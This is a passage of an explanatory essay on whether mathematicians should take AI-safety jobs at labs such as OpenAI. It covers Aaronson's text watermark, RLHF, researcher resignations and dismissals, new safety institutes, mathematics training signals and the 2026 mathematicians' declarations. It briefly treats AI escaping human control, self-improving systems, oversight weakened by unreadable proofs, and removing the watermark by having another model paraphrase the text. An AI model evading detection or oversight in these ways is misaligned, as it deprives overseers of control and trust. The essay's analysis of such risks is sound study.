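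AI for mathematics is often capabilities research, because a model that gets better at finding proofs is more capable. Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT in 2025 to settle an open question about an accelerated form of gradient descent, then joined OpenAI. Sawhney, a combinatorialist at Columbia, and Bubeck, who had left Princeton for Microsoft years earlier, helped write *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which collects cases of researchers using the model on their own problems. Ono can't write Axiom's code. Much of his job is explaining to its engineers how mathematicians work, and he told *Physics Today* that he had written three internal papers for them in one week.

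Barak kept his post at Harvard and helped develop deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall OpenAI's written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Aaronson's main project was more mathematical. He designed a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that lets a company recognise text its model generated.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability *p* and normally picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens together fix a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the largest value of

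*r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Suppose "cat" has probability 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. If *r* is 0.5 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", the scores are about 0.42 and 0.08, and the model writes "cat". If *r* for "dog" were 0.9, its score would be 0.59 and the model would write "dog". Averaged over all values of *r*, the model writes "cat" exactly 80% of the time, so a reader without the key notices no difference.

Someone with the key can recalculate *r* for every token in a text. In text written by a person, *r* averages about 0.5. If a model chose repeatedly between two equally likely tokens, *r* averages 2/3, because the model always chose the token with the larger of two random numbers. Over 400 such choices, that gap is more than 11 standard deviations. The signal vanishes when the model has no real choice, as when it recites a famous speech, and a paraphrase by another model can remove it.

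An OpenAI engineer built a working prototype, but the company didn't release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that staff had debated the tool for about two years. In a company survey, nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said the tool would put them off. OpenAI also had a reasonable concern about the effect on people who write in a second language. Still, Aaronson's access let him solve the problem but gave him no control over what OpenAI did with the solution, and people who argue for joining a lab tend to conflate access with control.

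### Tsimerman, OpenAI and MAISI

Tsimerman had worried about AI for years before he joined a company. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies ways AI could lead to the death of everyone, or nearly everyone. In some scenarios people misuse AI, and in others it escapes human control. Tsimerman and Critch presented these scenarios as possibilities that people can still work to avoid.

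He was also losing confidence in his profession. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he expected AI to do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared he would be preparing them for careers that might not exist. He thought mathematicians could help explain how groups of AI agents behave, and could prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways.

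After winning the Fields Medal on 23 July 2026, Tsimerman said he would be starting a position at OpenAI (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*). He thought the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). A few days later he welcomed an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies asked for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development, so he evidently didn't think that joining a lab meant wanting it to go faster.

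In late August he discussed the move on mathbabe's podcast *AI Skeptics* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and where he is scientific director.

He probably took up the OpenAI post. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported on 8 September that he had taken leave from Toronto to work on safety at the company. It is much less clear whether he stayed. Two days later, Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* described him as a Toronto professor who was shifting his focus to MAISI, and quoted him at length without mentioning OpenAI. Neither article reports that he resigned or explains how he would combine the two roles.

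MAISI has no affiliation with a company or a larger institution, so it matters whether its scientific director still works for OpenAI. If he does, people will reasonably ask how freely the institute can criticise OpenAI. If he has left, the best-known recruit to safety work at a lab moved to an outside institute within about seven weeks of announcing the job. That wouldn't show that he was disappointed, because he may have planned the institute all along.

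Tsimerman's public argument for mathematics would apply at either employer. In a conference talk, *AI Safety and Mathematics*, he argued that designing a superintelligent system that avoids catastrophe would still be extremely complicated even if people got security and policy right. On 30 November he made the argument to a general audience in a TIME article, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026).

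### What a lab can offer

Lab staff can study a model months before the public sees it. For some of the mathematics, the history of a model's training matters even more than this early access. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to record each new piece of structure as training creates it, and Timaeus follows the learning coefficient as a network develops. Outsiders can practise on Pythia, whose makers published many intermediate versions of its weights, but they would need the maker's cooperation to do the same for a frontier model.

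People also join labs to influence decisions, with mixed results. Jan Leike, who recruited Aaronson, quit OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and moved to Anthropic. An academic can also have formal power without joining the staff. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, leads an OpenAI safety panel that can halt a model's release. Nathan Calvin of the policy non-profit Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in a lawsuit, told Fortune (2025) that Kolter seemed a good choice. Calvin thought OpenAI's safety commitments could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, but could also have no practical effect.

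Successes inside a lab are harder to see than failures, so Leike's departure doesn't prove that insiders achieve nothing. If a safety researcher talks a company out of a risky release, the public may never hear that the release was proposed.

### Helping the wrong side of the company

Safety research inside a lab can improve the lab's products, and so speed up the race it was meant to make safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then rewards the model for answers the second network rates highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI as a step towards alignment. A few years later it helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

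Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), partly by arguing that companies would soon have used something similar anyway. That argument is plausible. If it is right, the research did less harm than critics think, but it also deserves less credit for any good it did.

The value of a mathematician joining a lab depends on who would otherwise get the job and what the mathematician would otherwise do. Suppose the mathematician would do 10 units of useful safety work at the lab, and the next candidate would do 8. Joining adds only 2 units, so it would be better to do 3 units outside that nobody else would do. If the next candidate would do only 5, joining adds 5 and is the better choice. Nobody can measure these quantities, but it is still a mistake to compare a lab job with doing nothing.

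Refusing to do capabilities work also has less effect if the company will just hire someone else. It has more effect when the person is exceptional or when others follow. This is why the academic who started the thread *mathematicians are feeling the doom* wanted to reach many colleagues. According to the thread, some of them were going to OpenAI without having thought for even five minutes about the danger to humanity.

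The academic thought persuading such people not to join would be much easier than turning them into safety researchers. This view was based on the academic's own private conversations, which had led about 20 people to put the chance of AI doom above 5%. The academic had considered having them with ten times as many people but hesitated, because the conversations seemed to work only where there was already trust.

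Believing that AI is dangerous can also lead a mathematician to join a lab. Tsimerman took the danger as seriously as almost any mathematician, and he chose OpenAI because of it. Someone who fears AI and hears that labs need safety researchers may find an offer from one more attractive.

Several replies suggest the plan would be even harder to carry out. One participant thought people find it harder to understand what not to do than what to do, and that they resist admitting a problem is real if they see no way to engage with it. Mathematicians may find it especially hard to see what not to do, because attempting a problem in mathematics rarely makes it worse. If this is right, the two aims are connected, because colleagues will listen to "don't join" more readily when they have somewhere else to go. The same participant conceded that working at a lab would be more reasonable if the main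 danger were people misusing AI.

Refusal has one clear advantage in that it requires no new skill. A topologist who stays in topology also avoids a risk raised by another participant, who worried that as more people enter AI safety, the average newcomer understands the strategic situation less well and may do harm while trying to help.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His main fear was that AI systems would begin to improve their own capabilities automatically. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI (PBS, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about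 the dangers of AI development*), and he called on other staff to rethink their work.

People often suspect that warnings of this kind are advertising, since saying a technology could end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. By then his announcement had more than 115 million views.

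In reply, Anthropic's head of alignment shared Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). A columnist in Fortune (2026) thought this reply showed how grave the situation was, but criticised Coxon for giving the public too little information and evidence.

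Both points seem fair. Giving up the shares is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote but weak evidence that he was right. His case also has less to do with safety teams than some coverage might suggest, because he worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He therefore stopped doing capabilities research, and his experience is little evidence of whether safety researchers at Anthropic can change its decisions. The head of alignment agreed with him about the danger but stayed.

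In the same week, Paul Christiano moved in the opposite direction. He had left OpenAI in 2021 to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, for which he thought the company "isn't the best" place, according to Fortune (2023). He then ran ARC. By September 2026 he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he announced that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's non-profit. His two moves suggest that the best place to work depends on how much time is left. A theory that needs ten years is easier to develop outside a lab, but if the danger may come within a year or two, it makes more sense to work near the models. This is one person's judgement, though few people have worked both inside and outside a lab for as long.

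### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

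The three researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

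Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. A company may have good reasons to withhold information even from a trusted evaluator, for instance when the information describes a security weakness. But the two accounts overlap enough to show that OpenAI decides what its safety staff may tell outsiders, investigates possible breaches itself, and can dismiss those involved. A university researcher who publishes an unwelcome result about OpenAI's models might lose access to them but would keep their job.

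The dismissals are probably more informative than the other episode about where to work, because these people did safety research and the dispute involved an outside check on the company. Still, three people is a very small sample, and most safety staff at the labs have not experienced anything similar.

### Places to work outside

MAISI is the option designed most directly for mathematicians. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors at a time to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with developers of advanced models. The institute will run seminars and working groups like a mathematics department, but will skip peer review where necessary and publish through lecture notes or blogs. Tsimerman told Be Giant that MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped". The first full semester begins in January 2027.

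Hemmadi reports that the institute has US$10 million in initial funding from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. If the institute spent all of it on two full semesters, that would be about $167,000 per place. That is generous for half a year, but the institute also has to pay for staff and premises, and it will need more money to last.

An institute outside the labs, such as MAISI, can still depend on money from people with a stake in those labs. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Open Philanthropy's funding, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't mean that anyone will tell MAISI what to prove.

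ARC is a small non-profit in Berkeley that, according to MATS, wants people with a strong mathematical background. It suits someone who would enjoy working for years on estimation and the conjecture about coincidences. Timaeus works on singular learning theory. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder who came to AI safety from physics, describes this work in *AI DOOM*, an episode of the podcast Manifold. Resolution, the newest of the three, has already had to turn applicants away. Reliable figures for the three groups' staff and budgets are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge how many more mathematicians they could take.

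The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays researchers to work on alignment where they already are. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed AI debate while at OpenAI and later moved to the institute, announced more than £15 million for alignment and control research. The project also offers computing power. Irving (2025) lists other governments, industry, venture capitalists and philanthropists as partners, and Anthropic was a partner at launch. The institute invites work on several problems, including whether theorists can put an upper limit on how quickly a model loses its safety constraints when someone trains it further. A mathematician could start on that question with pencil and paper, then test the answer on a small open model.

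ARIA, the other British public funder, made its 15 smaller grants in an area called Mathematics for Safe AI. In August 2026 it merged that area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, so mathematicians who want a later grant will probably have to compete with people from more fields.

A university post is still the obvious choice for theoretical work that takes years, because researchers there don't need a lab's permission to do it. In November 2025, for example, Edmund Lau lectured at the University of Sydney on results from his doctoral thesis. The results extend the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that compresses the data most, to singular models such as neural networks.

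Pay is much lower at the start of a career outside the labs. MATS (2026) offers its fellows $5,000 a month, a rate of $60,000 a year, along with housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. If a fast AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the computing budget would rent five or six of them all month. That is plenty for experiments on small networks but far too little to train a frontier model. Many of the fellowship's mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the boundary between working inside and outside the labs is blurred.

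Professors who keep their university salary sacrifice less, and not every company pays enormous sums. Ono's salary at Axiom is similar to what he earned at Virginia, though he also has shares.

### Which problems need a lab?

The problem a mathematician wants to work on often settles the matter before pay or principle comes into it.

| Problem | What it requires | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
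| How long a proof two FairBots need before they cooperate | A laptop, or nothing | Anywhere, including a mathematics department |
| Which goal a small network will learn | Many cheap training runs | A university or non-profit with a grant |
| What changes inside a frontier model as it trains | The company's training records | A lab, or outside with a lab's cooperation |
| Whether a new model is safe to release | Access to the model and freedom to publish bad news | Outside, with access the company can't easily withdraw |

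Most of Levine's problems belong in the first two rows. The usual argument for joining a lab is weak for these problems, so an academic who joins one needs another reason, such as money, colleagues or the hope of influence. Labs also have less reason to pay for such work if it won't affect a product soon.

Tsimerman's argument for working inside a lab is strongest for the third row. Nobody knows whether results about small networks carry over to large ones, and lab staff are best placed to find out. They can also tell outside theorists when an assumption is false for real models, if their employer lets them publish.

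The work in the last row needs people both inside and outside the labs. An employee may know that a model behaves badly but be unable to tell anyone, while an outsider is free to speak but may never see the evidence. Evaluators such as METR try to combine access to the evidence with the freedom to speak about it, but they depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. If Korbak's account of the dismissals is right, those employees can lose their jobs for doing so.

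## What influence do mathematicians have as a profession?

In 2026, organised mathematicians got OpenAI to change some of the ways it publishes mathematics. They had no visible effect on AI safety, and mostly weren't trying to have one. Their largest statements were about credit, students and human understanding.

Mathematicians may have had more influence by supplying the problems, proofs and tests that made AI good at mathematics than by organising. The first of Xiaoyu He's three premises is that this skill is now speeding up AI research in general. That is plausible, but the evidence is patchy.

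### Mathematics as a training signal

Labs train models to do mathematics largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so the right attempts score 0.75 and the wrong ones score −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones.

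If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts will include both right and wrong ones, but if it solves the problem 1% of the time, only 8% will. Training therefore needs many problems of graded difficulty, which mathematicians had already written for textbooks, competitions and papers.

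Mathematics also exists almost entirely as text, as Gamburd points out, so a model that handles only text can work on the whole subject. Gamburd adds that this training doesn't favour legible proofs, because a proof checker gives the same result whether or not anyone can follow the proof. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee the model by reading its work.

It is less clear whether training a model on mathematics also makes it better at programming. In 2025 Yang Chen and co-authors at Nvidia trained an open model with 14 billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on competition mathematics and by about 6 on programming problems. The same year, Maggie Huan and co-authors compared more than 20 open models and found that most gains in mathematics did not carry over to other areas. Reinforcement learning on mathematics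 did tend to help in other areas, but training a model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities.

These were small models by the standards of late 2026. Labs can also check code automatically by running it, so they can train programming skill directly without relying on transfer.

There is less evidence about research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI's claim that better mathematical reasoning makes AI a stronger research partner, but OpenAI sells the model. A more concrete example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes and tests changes to algorithms. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) mentions that these algorithms include some used to train its own language model. In 2025, one of its improvements cut the training time of Gemini by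 about 1%. Klainerman regards such results as improvements to single components under human direction, which he thinks is radically different from a self-sustaining process.

If mathematical reasoning makes up a tenth of the work in AI research, an AI that did it instantly would make research only 1.11 times as fast, because the other nine tenths would take as long as before. For a larger effect, mathematical skill would also have to help with other work, such as writing code and designing experiments. The training experiments suggest that it helps somewhat with code, but how much mathematical skill contributes to the speed-up inside a lab is unknown.

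### Tests that mathematicians wrote

Mathematicians have contributed more deliberately by writing tests. More than 60 of them wrote problems for FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. Each problem has an answer that a program can check. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December, and some of the mathematicians had not known they were helping a lab. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open with the contributors.

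First Proof, which appeared in early 2026, instead took ten questions from its authors' unpublished research and asked for full proofs, which experts had to mark. OpenAI published attempts at all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company considered at least five of them likely to be correct after hearing from experts. It had also been confident about another, which turned out to be wrong.

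Mathematicians could write safety tests in the same way. In one test, a model would translate a requirement from English into Lean, and a program would try the translation on hidden cases. For the purchasing agent described earlier, a hidden case might involve overspending. The careless budget rule would accept it and fail the test. Another test could mix true statements with subtly false ones and count how often the model claims to have proved a false one.

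The drawback is that a lab could train a model on any test a program can mark, using the marks as rewards. The model might then become careful about budgets in Lean without becoming more careful elsewhere. Whether care transfers to other tasks is at least as uncertain as whether skill does.

### From Leiden to the Fields medallists

The organisers of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025 wanted the profession to have more control over AI tools. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) calls for academic infrastructure that doesn't depend on any one company, and favours benchmarks owned by the mathematical community. It also proposes a statement of ethical principles, which it compares to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. Unlike those biologists, who were restricting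 their own experiments, mathematicians don't run the frontier models.

The statement became the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026. The Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop, reports that the International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Under the declaration, mathematicians remain responsible for the correctness and originality of their work and should disclose their use of AI. According to the University of Edinburgh, the declaration also asks companies to meet the standards expected of academic research. In July, the declaration's *Signatories* page listed 4,443 names.

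Little of this concerns safety in the sense of preventing serious harm. The closest part is probably the advice to governments to discount the hype, oversee the AI industry more closely and provide public computing, which The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* covers. The last recommendation to individuals, listed in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, is to evaluate the ethical consequences of their work and act on them. A mathematician could take that as a reason to refuse a job at a lab or to accept one in safety.

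The companies made no obvious concession. In August OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its models, and said it was still testing new models on open research problems. On 8 September it announced its Navier–Stokes result by press release.

Three days later, Terence Tao published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sign of new understanding, but that AI companies now pursue solutions for their own sake. They complain about rushed announcements and missing citations, and fear that mathematicians' way of passing on ideas will break down.

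The medallists use a term from AI safety when they call the two sides' goals "severely misaligned". The term fits because the coin-collecting agent also learned to pursue something that had only coincided with the goal. By issues that "all of humanity might face", they mean losing sight of what work is for. They don't discuss loss of human control or catastrophic misuse. They ask mathematicians, companies and society to deal with these issues urgently, but make no more specific demand.

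Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 22 September, according to Martin Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). The Royal Society letter about existential risk had far fewer signatures, but only Fellows signed it.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes an early, dismissive reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicts that the objections "will not age well". He accepts that understanding is the true value of mathematics, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully.

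### Advising OpenAI

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, according to the group's home page, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, known as AGMAI. Its nine members are unpaid and include Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration, and Timothy Gowers, who hadn't.

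The group advises on mathematics, not safety. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), member Melanie Matchett Wood declined to discuss wider limits on AI, saying she was "not expert enough". Her modesty is reasonable, but it also shows that eminent mathematicians don't automatically consider themselves qualified to speak about AI in general.

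AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September, after a survey that drew over 600 replies. Its first recommendation is that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The other recommendations are for labs that continue to do so. A week later OpenAI released its batch of results, 722 papers according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

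| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Said it would continue |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for every result | Published 10 summaries for 372 groups of results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on about 4,000 attempts |
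| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Released Lean versions of many |
| Pay for work on human understanding, through independent non-profits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's recommendations, which is a fair description for some of the smaller ones. It defended further testing by saying that it helps the company develop tools for scientists. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) replied that OpenAI had ignored the group's central point, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

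Hairer had anticipated part of this before the recommendations came out, writing that labs could ignore the group or use its words for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about companies publishing results badly if they had refused to say how to publish them well. Jérôme Buzzi objected in a comment that companies could easily have hired academics to teach them these standards if they had been interested, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

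The October release supports both of them to some extent. OpenAI might not have published the figure of 4,000 attempts unprompted, and without it outsiders could not have told how selective the successes were. But the company conceded nothing on the request that would have required the biggest sacrifice from it.

### Safety at the Harvard summit

On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes ten main recommendations. The sixth is for lasting partnerships between academia, industry and government "to advance discovery, human understanding, and AI safety". The recommendation doesn't define AI safety or include any specific safety action for labs.

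Much of the report is about careers. It advises departments to give more weight to exposition, good questions and shared tools, and less to being the first to prove a theorem, especially when AI can produce the proof easily. Departments may also want to let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements for now.

The report also recommends flexible leave, joint appointments and internships to make it easier to move between universities and other employers. This would help a mathematician who wanted to spend a year on safety at a lab and then return. It would also help labs recruit, which would weaken any attempt to influence them by refusing to join. The careers advice is for departments and includes little that companies could accept or refuse.

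### Criticism from within mathematics

Lior Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies but not about the mathematics profession. The medallists wrote that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". Pachter, a computational biologist who worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, disputes this with cases from research related to the Navier–Stokes equations.

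Juliusz Schauder, whose work became basic to the subject, couldn't get a university post because of antisemitism among mathematicians. After the Nazis came to power he asked colleagues around the world for help, but many declined, and the Germans murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard early in her career that people didn't hire women. Only one of the 25 medallists who signed the declaration is a woman. Pachter also finds it ironic that the medallists criticised rushed announcements, since they admit they had no time to consult widely on the declaration.

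None of this excuses the companies, but it affects how far the profession can act together. Young mathematicians, who have the least secure jobs, would have to sacrifice the most in a boycott, and they have less reason to do so for a profession that hasn't looked after them.

Klainerman disagrees with the safety argument itself and calls fears of extinction widely exaggerated. Training improves a model at objectives that people supply, and he asks what loss function could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many components of a cell but can't yet assemble a living one from simple chemicals.

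The comparison shows that good components don't automatically add up to a process that sustains itself. But AI companies start from a better position than the chemists, because a working research process already exists and they can hand it over to machines one part at a time. An AI system could also do serious harm without discovering anything like general relativity, if it were competent at ordinary tasks and had the wrong goal. Klainerman partly accepts this, since he includes failures of control among the dangers that deserve immediate attention.

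He proposes an academic AI consortium of the US National Science Foundation, American universities, the Simons Foundation and other private institutions. The consortium would give researchers powerful AI tools, with enforceable guarantees that nobody would train on their unpublished ideas or share them without consent. It could negotiate protected access to commercial models, run models itself or support their development.

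The consortium is meant to protect scientists' ideas, either by running its own models or by getting protected access to commercial ones. The choice would also matter for safety. If the consortium ran its own models, academics could study the weights and training records without a lab's permission, which they would still need as customers using commercial models.

### What could mathematicians withhold?

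Withholding something gives mathematicians influence only if the labs need it and can't easily get it elsewhere. This is no longer true of mathematical problems. Much of AI's success in mathematics has come from questions posed by Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes. Erdős, who died in 1996, published thousands of them, so mathematicians can't withhold them now. Models can also write new problems, as Levine's did.

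Mathematicians could still keep their current questions private, and these would make good tests of AI models because no model has trained on them. But secrecy would harm mathematics before it harmed an AI lab. Gamburd fears a return to the time of Tartaglia, who revealed his solution of the cubic equation only under an oath of secrecy.

Labs also need fewer experts to guide the models. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A general refusal to work for labs would be hard to make effective in any case. If there were 20,000 research mathematicians and the labs wanted 50, 200 would still be available even if 99% refused. Professors can't stop their students from joining labs either, though they could steer some of them towards safety through the thesis topics they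 suggest.

Expert review is harder to replace. Lean can certify a proof, but someone still has to work out what the proof explains and whose ideas it uses. OpenAI's promise to fund workshops suggests it wants this help, or at least the goodwill that comes with it. Klainerman wants mathematicians to set standards of verification, attribution and openness, and to work only with companies that meet them. Mathematicians could add a safety condition, such as access for independent evaluators, but in 2026 they bargained mainly over credit and understanding.

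Prestige may be the most valuable thing mathematicians have to offer. In *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026), the computer scientist Joshua Grochow describes AI companies' sales pitch as a claim that they have solved the hardest thing there is and can therefore solve everything. That pitch is more convincing when mathematicians confirm that a result matters. A lab can hire 50 mathematicians more easily than it can win the approval of thousands, so the profession's size gives it more influence when its members withhold approval than when they refuse jobs.

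Companies do seem to notice disapproval. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised it. But the company lost little by withdrawing, and solving the Riemann hypothesis will impress investors whatever mathematicians declare.

OpenAI has also restricted its own mathematical work. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. So OpenAI can stop work on at least one kind of problem. It did so because of a concrete security risk, but not when mathematicians asked it to for the sake of human understanding.
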